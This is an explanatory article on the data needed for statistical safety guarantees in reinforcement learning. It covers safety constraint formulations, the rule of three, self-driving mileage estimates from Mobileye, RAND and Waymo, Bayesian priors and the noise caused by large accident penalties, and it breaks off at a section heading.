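# Why statistical safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents can need infeasible amounts of data

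## What it means to guarantee that an agent stays in safe states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method for board games, robots and fine-tuning language models. Mistakes do little harm in chess but can injure people when the agent is a drone flying near them. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to keep an agent away from certain outcomes. Much of its theory concerns what someone would have to know, or how many runs they would have to watch, before they could claim that the agent avoids those outcomes.

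The standard model of the setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function P that gives the probability of reaching each possible next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent usually knows the states and actions but not P, which it can learn about only by acting and observing which state follows.

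A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, and in the most general case it may also depend on the whole run so far. Together, the MDP and the policy determine the probability of every possible run, even if nobody knows that probability.

The safe set contains the states the agent may occupy. The agent fails if it leaves this set even once, regardless of how it behaves afterwards. The horizon, H, is the number of steps a safety claim covers, and it may be infinite. A trial is one observed run, and the failure probability, p, is the chance that a trial contains a failure.

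### A robot on a walkway

A robot stands on a narrow walkway of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. It falls if it lands on position 0 or 8, and overshooting 8 counts as landing there. At each step the robot moves one cell left, stays, or moves one cell right. Then, with probability q and independently of the past, a gust of wind pushes it one cell to the right. Only the position after the wind counts, so a robot at 1 that moves left falls unless a gust pushes it back to 1. The learner is not given q.

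The robot starts in cell 4 and follows one of two policies. The idle policy stays put in every cell, so the gusts carry the robot right and the fourth gust throws it off. The careful policy stays put in cells 1 to 6 and moves left in cell 7. Under this policy, the robot can only land on 6 or 7 from cell 7, and it drifts at most one cell to the right from any other cell. It therefore never falls, whatever q is.

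With q = 0.1, the idle robot falls within ten steps in about 1.3% of runs and within a hundred steps in about 99%. Over twenty ten-step runs of each robot, there is about a three in four chance that neither robot ever falls.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The robot is safe" could mean that its expected cost is low, that it rarely fails at any one step, that it rarely fails during a mission of H steps, or that it never fails at all. People confuse these meanings, which can have serious consequences.

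Most algorithms express safety as a limit on expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and this is one of the most popular. It attaches a cost to each step, adds up the costs along the run, and requires the average total over runs to stay below a threshold. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. Part of the appeal is that a cost has the same mathematical form as a reward, so many of the same methods handle both.

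Individual runs can still exceed a limit on average damage, though. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left, collecting one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop collecting either. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If only *expected* damage must not exceed c, the best policy is to go left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. With c = 5, both policies average five units of damage, but the second exceeds five units in (5/6)⁶ of its episodes, or about a third. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) makes the general point that a small expected cost is compatible with a non-negligible probability of an unsafe run.

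A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. If the cost is 1 for every step spent in an unsafe state, the expected total is at least as large as the probability of ever being in one. An expected total below 0.01 therefore implies a failure probability below 1%, but an expected total below 25 implies nothing useful about that probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on expected cost can imply the requirement to stay in the safe set with high probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

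Discounting makes the problem worse. Many algorithms multiply a cost incurred at step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that later costs count for less. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) warn in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can then lower its cost by pushing violations far into the future. For example, with γ = 0.99, a robot that keeps to the walkway for 999 steps but is certain to walk off it at the thousandth has a discounted cost of about 0.00004.

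If a robot that is still on the walkway has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step, its chance of falling during a mission of H steps is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴴ.

| Steps in the mission | Duration at ten steps a second | Chance of at least one fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under two minutes | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 11.6 days | 99.995% |

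A risk that looks negligible at each step becomes a better-than-even chance of a fall in a little over a day. By the same arithmetic, a million-step mission with at most a 1% chance of failure needs a per-step risk of about one in a hundred million.

Wachi and colleagues show that even when the steps are not independent, the mission failure probability is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities. It can be much less. For example, a robot might have a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the factory with a fault that makes it fall off the walkway immediately, and no other risk of falling. At each step, the probability that it is off the walkway is one in a million. Over a million steps those probabilities add up to 1, but the chance that a mission contains a fall is still one in a million. So calculating the mission failure probability requires knowing how failures at different steps depend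 on each other, as well as the per-step probabilities.

A claim without a time limit is stricter still, because any constant per-step risk above zero makes a fall certain in the long run. If the wind has q = 10⁻⁹, the idle robot, at ten steps a second, will stand on the walkway for more than twelve years on average before it falls. The careful robot never falls. For most practical purposes the two robots are equally good, but whether the difference matters depends on how long the robot will be in service and how sure anyone is about q.

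### What ε and δ cover

Data come from a random process, so a claim based on data needs two allowances. The tolerance ε is the largest failure probability the claim permits or, for a learned policy, the largest shortfall from the best achievable policy. δ is the chance of drawing data that lead to a false claim, so the confidence is 1 − δ. A guarantee that the result is within ε with confidence 1 − δ is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The sample complexity is the number of samples needed to reach a given ε and δ.

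Testers might certify, with 95% confidence, that the robot falls in at most 1% of its missions. The 1% is ε, the highest fall rate the claim allows, so one mission in a hundred may end in a fall even if the claim is true. The remaining 5% is δ, which bounds the probability that unlucky test results lead the testers to certify a false claim. If a thousand teams followed the same procedure on a thousand robots, up to about fifty might issue a false certificate, and those certificates would put no limit on how often the fifty robots fall.

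Suppose a training procedure yields, with probability at least 95% (δ = 5%), a policy that fails in at most 1% of missions (ε = 1%). Accounting for randomness in both the training data and the mission, the guarantee allows a failure probability of just under 6% on the next mission. Most of that comes from δ, so reducing ε to one in a million while leaving δ at 5% would lower the total only to about 5%.

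Papers use different letters for these quantities. Mestres and colleagues require the robot to stay in the safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, so their δ corresponds to ε above. Alur and colleagues write p for the chance of being misled.

### The policy tested, the policy learned and the learning itself

A guarantee also has to be about something, and there are three candidates that a phrase like "the agent is safe" leaves open.

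The simplest case is a fixed policy, which no longer changes after training. It has some unknown failure probability p. Testers run the policy and count failures. The smaller the p they want to claim, the more runs without a failure they need.

A guarantee about the policy that training *will* output concerns the learning algorithm rather than a particular policy, and it has to hold before anyone has seen the policy. It must also cover every environment the algorithm might be run in, which on the walkway means every value of q. Alur and colleagues give a standard form, the PAC-MDP guarantee. The algorithm outputs a new candidate policy at every iteration, and with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N iterations produce a candidate more than ε short of the best possible policy. The definition is demanding because N may depend only on the number of states and actions, the size of the specification,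 ε and δ, and not on the unknown transition probabilities.

That definition limits the number of bad iterations but not when they happen. It also measures shortfall against the best available policy, which never falls on the walkway but might elsewhere. If even the best policy fails in three runs out of ten, an algorithm can meet the guarantee with a policy that fails slightly more often.

The third candidate is the agent's behaviour during training, and keeping that behaviour safe is called safe exploration. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, treat training as a sequence of policies. They require the last policy to earn the most reward, and every policy after the first to keep its probability of being in an unsafe state below a bound. They exempt the first because they assume that nothing is known about the environment in advance.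 Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the first policy to be safe too, so they assume prior knowledge in the form of a rough model of the dynamics, a known limit on how wrong that model can be, and at least one policy that is safe under all dynamics within that limit. They define safety by expected cost and apply that definition to every episode of training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out a stricter family of formulations, in which the constraint must hold with probability one, even while the agent is learning.

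On the walkway, an agent can learn from experience whether the wind can carry it from 7 to 8 only by staying at 7. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that random exploration inherently conflicts with guaranteeing a safety specification. Few popular methods try to resolve this conflict. Wachi and colleagues list algorithms for the expected-cumulative-cost problem, and of those that learn by interacting with the environment, only DOPE has a safety guarantee during training.

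Even a guarantee that covers every policy in training can allow many failures. If each policy may fail in 1% of runs and training takes 10,000 runs, about a hundred runs can fail while every policy meets its constraint. The guaranteed confidence also decreases with each policy update. In the analysis by Mestres and colleagues, the probability that the safety bound holds throughout K updates is at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the allowed probability of error at a single update. If δ̄ is 0.001, this lower limit reaches zero after a thousand updates, so a long training process needs a far smaller δ̄ from the start.

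### Evidence from runs and proof from a model

One of the two ways to support any of these claims is a statistical guarantee, which starts from observed runs. It needs a δ because an unsafe robot can get through testing without failing by chance. When the data are a finite record of runs without failures, it also needs an ε, because such a record cannot rule out a failure too rare to have shown up. The guarantee also assumes that the robot will work in the same conditions as in testing, so two weeks of tests in calm weather are poor evidence that it will be safe in rougher weather.

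A proof of safety relies on a model of the environment. The proof for the careful robot assumed that the wind pushes at most one cell to the right, so no cell from 1 to 7 leads to a fall. It required no runs, no value of q and no horizon, and its conclusion holds forever as long as that assumption is true. But the proof gives no warning if the assumption is false, and it then guarantees nothing. For example, a single two-cell gust would throw off a robot at cell 7 whichever way it moved.

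Krasowski writes that a proof needs a model of the system and the relevant parts of its surroundings, and a specification precise enough for a machine to evaluate. Checking an autonomous car's policy in advance would require working through every traffic situation that could arise, and repeating the whole check after every update to the policy. This is one reason researchers often prove properties of a shield, a component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions, and leave the policy free to change.

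The strength of a safety guarantee depends on what is known about the environment's dynamics. Goodall and colleagues grade the possible guarantees for shields. Exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics can support a guarantee with probability one, and a deliberately pessimistic model supports a worst-case guarantee. Known transition probabilities give a definite failure probability. A model learned from data gives only a high-confidence guarantee, with δ now bounding the probability that the model is wrong. Vignola and colleagues, for example, use the data so far to compute a band of plausible dynamics that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains the true dynamics in every episode of training. They also point out that data alone is not enough, because no policy can be certified as safe without some structural assumption about the unknown dynamics. In the walkway example, this means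 someone has to supply the limit on the wind before the robot takes its first step.

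## How many failure-free trials are needed to show that failures are rare

Suppose testers run a fixed policy n times, see no failure, and want to conclude that its failure probability p is at most ε.

If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that all n end without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy with p above ε does not deserve the certificate, but it still earns one with that probability. The worst case is a policy only just over the limit, so testers keep the risk of a false certificate down to δ by making n large enough that (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. When ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly ε, and taking logarithms gives

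n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the testers need about 3/ε clean runs. For ε = 1%, the exact number is 299. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule also gives the highest failure probability that the testers cannot rule out after n clean runs, which is about 3/n. If 1,500 people take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the drug may still harm up to one person in 500.

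On the walkway, twenty ten-step runs without a fall rule out only fall rates above about 14%. The idle robot's true fall rate in a wind with q = 0.1 is 1.3%, and testers would need about 230 such runs to rule out a rate that high.

The number of trials n depends much more on the tolerated failure rate ε than on the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies n by 2.3, while making ε fifty times smaller multiplies it by fifty. Analysing the same pass-or-fail record differently can't reduce n. Any fixed rule that would certify a perfect robot must certify every robot that records no failures, and a robot with a failure rate just over ε will record none in n trials with probability of about (1 − ε)ⁿ.

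Each trial also has to be as long as the mission in the claim. To show that a robot fails in at most one in a thousand missions of a million steps each, testers need about 3,000 failure-free missions, or three billion steps. At ten steps a second, that would take one robot nine and a half years, or a hundred robots five weeks. To show a failure rate of at most one in a million missions, the hundred robots would need 95 years. Testers could divide the steps into runs of any length if every step carried the same independent risk. But if a motor overheats after twenty hours of continuous use, ten-minute runs will never reveal it, however many there are.

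### When a run does fail

One failure does not end the matter, but it makes the claim more expensive. The testers now have to allow for two kinds of lucky record, one with no failures and one with a single failure, so the condition becomes

(1 − ε)ⁿ + nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ δ

A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7/ε runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε, and a test that allows two needs about 6.3/ε. For ε = 1%, the test needs 299 runs if no failures are allowed, 473 if one is allowed, and 628 if two are allowed.

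These numbers hold only if the testers decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan for 299 clean runs, see one failure, and then extend the test to 473 runs, certifying the robot if it doesn't fail again. A robot that fails in 1% of runs now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Good policies can also fail the test. A policy whose failure probability is half the permitted ε completes 3/ε runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one whose failure probability is a tenth of ε does so 74% of the time. So 3/ε runs is the least data that could support the claim, and a developer whose policy is only slightly better than required should expect to need far more.

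### Four premises

None of this is infeasible in itself. At ten steps a second, 299 ten-step runs take five minutes. To conclude that testing cannot establish safety, one has to add four premises:

1. The failure probability that people will tolerate is tiny.
2. The only evidence is whether each of a number of independent trials ended in failure.
3. The trials take place under the conditions of deployment.
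4. Any change to the policy voids the evidence collected before it.

Together they imply that every version of the policy needs its own ln(1/δ)/ε real-world trials, with a very small ε. Each can be questioned.

Counting only failures discards most of what happens in a run. A robot that spends a run teetering in cell 7 without failing is recorded the same way as one that never leaves cell 4. Testers can sometimes learn more per trial from near-misses, simulation or redundant components. However, the assumption that trials are independent is often optimistic. If one robot in a hundred leaves the factory with a dangerous fault, a million runs of a single robot test only one robot for that fault.

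Even a long failure-free record is limited evidence of safety if the tests leave out conditions the robot will face. If 1% of missions will take place in snow and no test run did, the robot might fail every time it snows, so no number of failure-free runs in dry weather can show that its failure probability is below 1%. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make a similar complaint about cars that collect "low value" miles on empty roads.

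They also insist on restarting the tests after every change, because testers cannot know whether even a one-line change to the planning software has introduced a new kind of failure. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) agree in *Certified Control* that a code change invalidates the statistical evidence. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a fix to the indicator lights is unlikely to affect the brakes. But that judgment depends on knowing how the car is designed. The number of failure-free miles doesn't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous, so keeping the old data requires some limit on how much the policy's behaviour has changed.

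### Thirty billion miles, or ninety

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, wanted to show that counting miles could not validate a self-driving car. They proved in Lemma 1 that an event with probability p₁ below 0.1 has at least an e⁻² chance, or about 13.5%, of never occurring in 1/p₁ independent samples. The proof sets x = p₁ in the inequality 1 − x ≥ e⁻²ˣ, which holds for x in this range, and raises both sides to the power 1/p₁. The bound is loose, since the actual chance of no occurrence is between 35% and 37%.

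Corollary 1 applies this to two cars, one that never has accidents and one that has them with a probability p₁ that is small but still too high. Any deterministic validation procedure that receives 1/p₁ samples has a constant probability of failing to distinguish them, meaning that this probability does not shrink as p₁ gets smaller. This is because both cars can produce the same accident-free record, and a deterministic procedure must then give the same result for both.

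Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at about one per million hours. They assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which makes the target 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour. They put the data required at the inverse of that rate, 10⁹ hours, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

By the paper's own lemma, thirty billion miles is too few. A car that has a fatal accident once in 10⁹ hours on average has a 37% chance of driving 10⁹ hours, or thirty billion miles, without one. A clean record of that length therefore gives only 63% confidence that the accident rate is no higher than that. Reaching 95% confidence takes about ninety billion miles, and 99% takes about 138 billion. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that even thirty billion miles is out of reach.

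### Testing against the human record

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, works through the same problem with a more modest target, which is to show that driverless cars are about as safe as human drivers, or somewhat safer. Its benchmark for human drivers is the US record for 2013, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. (The Mobileye paper's rate for human drivers, one fatal accident per million hours, is about three times as high, at about 3.3 per 100 million miles if the average speed is 30 miles an hour.) To convert miles into years, the study assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles an hour.

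| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate below the human one, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

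The top row applies the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The figures in the second row are larger because an estimate that accurate requires the fleet to cause about 96 deaths. The bottom row also requires the test to detect the improvement 80% of the time when the cars really are 20% better.

Both figures concern a comparison with human drivers, but the zero-failure test needs 275 million miles rather than 11 billion because only a much safer fleet is likely to pass it. A fleet that is 20% safer than people would cause 2.4 deaths on average over 275 million miles and would have only a 9% chance of causing none. If the real improvement is 5% rather than 20%, the 11 billion miles rise to 215 billion.

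Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because they assumed the rate for human drivers was known exactly. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### What driverless fleets have logged

In 2021, Jackson and colleagues compared the 275 million miles with the 20 million that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Three months earlier, the total was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). The company says it drives more than four million miles a week, which would take the total past 350 million before the end of 2026.

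That distance is more than enough to support claims about injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, Waymo had roughly 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had over a thousand. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 3 and 58. Waymo did the comparison itself, and it raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 75% instead of 82%.

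The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). It also found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, though in Austin the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people did.

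Three of Waymo's five areas have had no crash with a serious injury or a death, which Waymo's tables show as a reduction of 100%. The rule of three is more informative because it estimates how high the true rate could plausibly be in each area.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Highest Waymo rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
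| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

In Atlanta, drivers no better than the human average would have had about a 15% chance of the same perfect record, so that record does not yet show an improvement. The perfect record in Austin is just strong enough to show one, and the record in Los Angeles is easily strong enough.

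Self-driving vehicles in Singapore covered 189,300 kilometres in the first nine months of 2026 without an accident that hurt anyone, according to The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026). Human drivers in Singapore have 0.37 such accidents per million kilometres, so they would have had a 93% chance of covering the same distance without one. The clean record rules out only rates above about 16 per million kilometres, more than forty times the human rate. Some of the vehicles had safety operators on board. In a later incident, an operator helped to brake and steer away from a pedestrian, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (2026).

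Claims about deaths are harder to support. Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's table, and they are not free of deaths. By late August 2026, Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions, none considered Waymo's fault, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). In two, human drivers ran into the back of an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body then struck a Waymo. That crash happened in Dallas in August, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), so it falls outside the period and the cities that Waymo's mileage covers.

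If the other two are counted over the 271.3 million miles, the highest rate not ruled out is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, twice the human figure of 1.09. Waymo would need about 580 million miles with no further deaths to lower that limit to 1.09. Leaving out crashes that other people caused would reduce the count to zero and the limit to 1.1, but it would make the comparison unfair, because the human figure includes everyone killed in a crash, whoever was to blame. The comparison is already rough because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's count covers only city streets. Clubic also notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

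Those miles were also driven by many versions of the software. At four million miles a week, a new version needs about sixteen months to collect 275 million miles of its own, and Waymo updates its cars more often than that. In mid-September 2026 it began sending out an update after one of its cars lost sight of a police officer who had signalled it to stop, drove on and hit another vehicle. This recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). If every change invalidates the earlier evidence, no current version will ever have enough failure-free miles to support a claim about deaths. Waymo instead decides whether a release is safe enough with a safety case, which is a structured argument from the design and the test results, and later uses the crash record to check that process.

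### Who sets the target

The required n is proportional to 1/ε, so whether testing is feasible depends largely on the target. Waymo's fleet would need sixteen months to drive enough miles without a fatal crash to show that it matches the death rate of human drivers. Showing a rate ten times lower would take 13 years, and showing one a thousand times lower would take 1,300 years.

The Mobileye researchers chose the thousandfold improvement themselves. They describe it as a reasonable assumption about what society will accept, inspired by the fatality rate of air bags and by aviation standards, and they note that 10⁻⁹ is the probability that a wing comes off an aircraft in mid-air. A demanding target also suited their case, because they were proposing a formal safety model as the alternative to counting miles. The target may still be right, since people may well be less forgiving of deaths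 caused by machines. But it rests on a judgement about public attitudes, and much of the infeasibility comes from setting the target so high.

A good argument for the lower target of matching human drivers is that cars even slightly safer than people would save lives. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test which wrongly rejects such cars prolongs the harm human drivers do.

The mileage needed depends on which human drivers the system must match. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, and critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suspect that comparisons with it mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The safety researcher Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, notes that newer cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about twelve years old. Kalra and Paddock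 put the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol at 41%. Excluding those crashes would lower the human death rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles and raise the number of miles needed without a death to about 470 million. In other research, Waymo compares its system with an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it cannot turn that comparison into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

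Outside driving, there may be no human record to match, but the scale of deployment can still suggest a target. If a robot will carry out N missions in service and its owners want to expect no more than one failure among them, they need p below 1/N. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 3N failure-free test missions, or three times the robot's working life. If they test for only a hundredth of its working life and see no failure, they can rule out only an expected total of more than 300 failures in service. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so a 275-million-mile test without a death would be compatible with about 33,000 deaths a year if driverless cars did all the driving.

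Waymo's mileage shows that a large enough fleet can collect this kind of evidence, but most of those miles come from carrying paying passengers on public roads. Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could demonstrate safety before release, and their hypothetical 100-car fleet would need 12.5 years without a failure to do it. If the evidence has to come from a fleet already in service, the public bears the risk while the developer is still measuring it. That may be acceptable for a car that is probably safer than a human driver, but it is much harder to justify for a system whose first failure could be a disaster.

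### What a prior adds

So far the testers have ignored what they knew before the first run. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities they assign to the possible values of p before testing. They then update these probabilities as results come in. Their final confidence is the probability that the claim is true given the data and the prior, which is a different quantity from the 1 − δ used above.

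A prior that expresses ignorance reduces the number of clean runs needed by only one. If the testers initially consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after n clean runs the probability that p exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. This is the earlier formula with n + 1 in place of n.

To save more, the prior has to contain real information. Suppose the testers believe, with probability π, that the policy never fails. Suppose also that if they are wrong, its failure probability is only just over ε, which is the hardest flaw to detect. Each clean run then raises the odds that the policy is sound by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), and the number of runs they need is about

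n ≈ [ln((1 − δ)/δ) − ln(π/(1 − π))] / ε

With π at 50%, reaching 95% confidence takes 2.9/ε runs, so the prior makes almost no difference. With π at 90%, it takes only 0.75/ε. With π at 95%, it takes no runs, because the prior is already at the desired confidence. A given prior saves the same number of runs at any confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, a prior of 90% lowers the requirement only from 6.9/ε to 4.7/ε.

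Testers can base a prior on earlier versions of the same policy or on similar systems, but then they need a reason to think that the new one will behave like the old ones. They can also base it on the system's design. Jackson and colleagues point out that statistical testing is independent of how engineers built the system, which is a strength but also a weakness, because the engineers cannot use the structure of the design to support their claim. Engineers trust a skyscraper because they have analysed the forces on it, not because they have built many copies and counted how many fell. On the walkway, someone who is 90% sure that a gust never moves the robot more than one cell can be at least 90% sure that the careful robot never falls. Someone who knows less about the wind will need more runs to reach the same conclusion.

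When the tolerated failure rate is very small, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles are about nine million hours of driving. Even if nobody had died in any of those hours, they would raise the odds that a car meets the target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, rather than just missing it, by less than 1%. Anyone who was 95% confident of that claim after the driving must have been almost exactly 95% confident before it.

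## Why learning a safe policy can take more data than testing one

So far we have only considered testing an existing policy. About three million runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy fails in at most one run in a million. Finding such a policy can take far more data. The learning algorithm has to detect accidents that almost never happen, choose among a huge number of policies and learn about situations it rarely encounters. If it learns in the real world, it may also have to cause some of the failures it is supposed to prevent.

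### Penalties large enough to deter rare accidents

The obvious way to teach an agent to avoid accidents is to give it a large negative reward for each one. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows how large that penalty has to be and how it affects learning.

Suppose a run earns a reward between −1 and 1 if it goes well and −r if it ends in an accident. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by about pr. When a car is learning to overtake, a rash policy might earn 0.5 more per run than a patient one because it completes more manoeuvres, but crash once in a million runs. With a penalty of 1,000, the crashes lower its average reward by only 0.001, so the algorithm will learn the rash policy. The patient policy has the higher average reward only if the penalty exceeds 500,000. To be sure that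 the algorithm learns to avoid accidents of probability p, designers need a penalty well above 1/p.

Such a penalty makes the reward extremely noisy. Lemma 3 of the paper puts the variance of a run's reward at no less than

pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

The variance is the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average squared reward, and the average reward is at most pr + 1 − p in absolute value. When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the average squared reward is much larger than the square of the average reward, so the variance is about pr².

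Take p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10⁶. The variance is then about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, so the average reward over n runs has a standard error of 1,000/√n. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 10⁸ runs, which would include about a hundred accidents. That precision is modest, because accidents lower this policy's average reward by 1, and a standard error of 0.1 is 10% of that. With a penalty of ten million, the same standard error would take 10¹⁰ runs. Dividing every reward by a million doesn't help, because the algorithm would then have to detect differences of a millionth between ordinary rewards.

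The amounts of data above are for evaluating one policy once, and learning requires many such evaluations. A policy-gradient method, the kind used in the paper, repeatedly estimates which small change to the policy would raise the average reward fastest, then makes that change. The estimate multiplies each run's reward, including the −10⁶ for an accident, by a term that shows how to make that run's actions more likely. With batches of 10,000 runs, about 99 batches in 100 contain no accident and so provide no evidence about how to avoid one. The remaining batch usually contains one accident, which lowers the average reward by 100 and outweighs the other runs in the estimate.

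The usual remedy for noisy gradients is to subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward, from the reward received. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They add that an algorithm has its first accident after 1/p runs on average, and conclude that any algorithm that optimises average reward needs at least that many runs. That conclusion depends on accidents being the only sign of danger. An algorithm that is also penalised for near-misses, or that trains in simulated runs starting just before a likely crash, could learn from fewer.

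Their solution was to take safety out of the reward. The learned part of their driving system chooses goals, such as a target speed and which cars to give way to. A planner that doesn't learn then looks for a path that meets those goals without breaking fixed rules, such as staying on the road and away from the predicted paths of other cars.

### Choosing among many policies

Training picks one policy out of many, so the chosen policy's good record may be partly luck. Suppose a thousand candidates each fail in just over 1% of runs, and developers test each one 299 times. About fifty will finish without a failure. If the developers choose one of the fifty and report its record as though they had tested no others, they will claim 95% confidence that it fails in less than 1% of runs, which is false.

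A simple correction uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. A policy whose failure probability is above p completes n runs without a failure with a chance of at most (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ. With K candidates, the chance that any such policy has a clean record is therefore at most about Ke⁻ᵖⁿ. To keep that below δ, the developers need

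n ≈ ln(K/δ) / p

The table applies this to p = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence, with runs of ten steps at ten steps a second.

| Number of candidates, K | Runs needed | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 35 days |
| 20 | 6.0 million | 69 days |
| 1,000 | 9.9 million | 115 days |
| 1 million | 16.8 million | 195 days |
| Every setting of a million-parameter network | 22 trillion | 700,000 years |

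Because the logarithm grows slowly, a million candidates need less than six times as many runs as one. The number in the last row is so large because a network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, and dividing by p gives about 2 × 10¹³ runs.

These run counts are for each candidate policy. On the walkway, testers could record the gusts once and replay them against every policy, because the wind doesn't depend on what the robot does. Where the surroundings react to the agent, as other drivers do, each candidate needs its own runs, so testing a million candidates would take a million times as many runs as testing one.

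The union bound shows that 22 trillion runs are enough, but it doesn't show that a learner needs that many. Many settings of a network produce the same behaviour, and training could reach only a tiny fraction of them. Policies that behave alike also tend to fail in the same runs, so adding up their separate chances overstates the risk.

Developers can also avoid the problem by freezing the policy after training and testing it on fresh runs. The test then involves only one candidate, so the 3/p rule applies again. If the policy fails, they can go back to training, provided they use new runs for the next test. Allowing for up to twenty attempts only doubles the number of runs in each test, to about 6/p. The number of possible policies therefore matters mainly to developers who want to use their training data as evidence of safety too.

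### States the agent rarely sees

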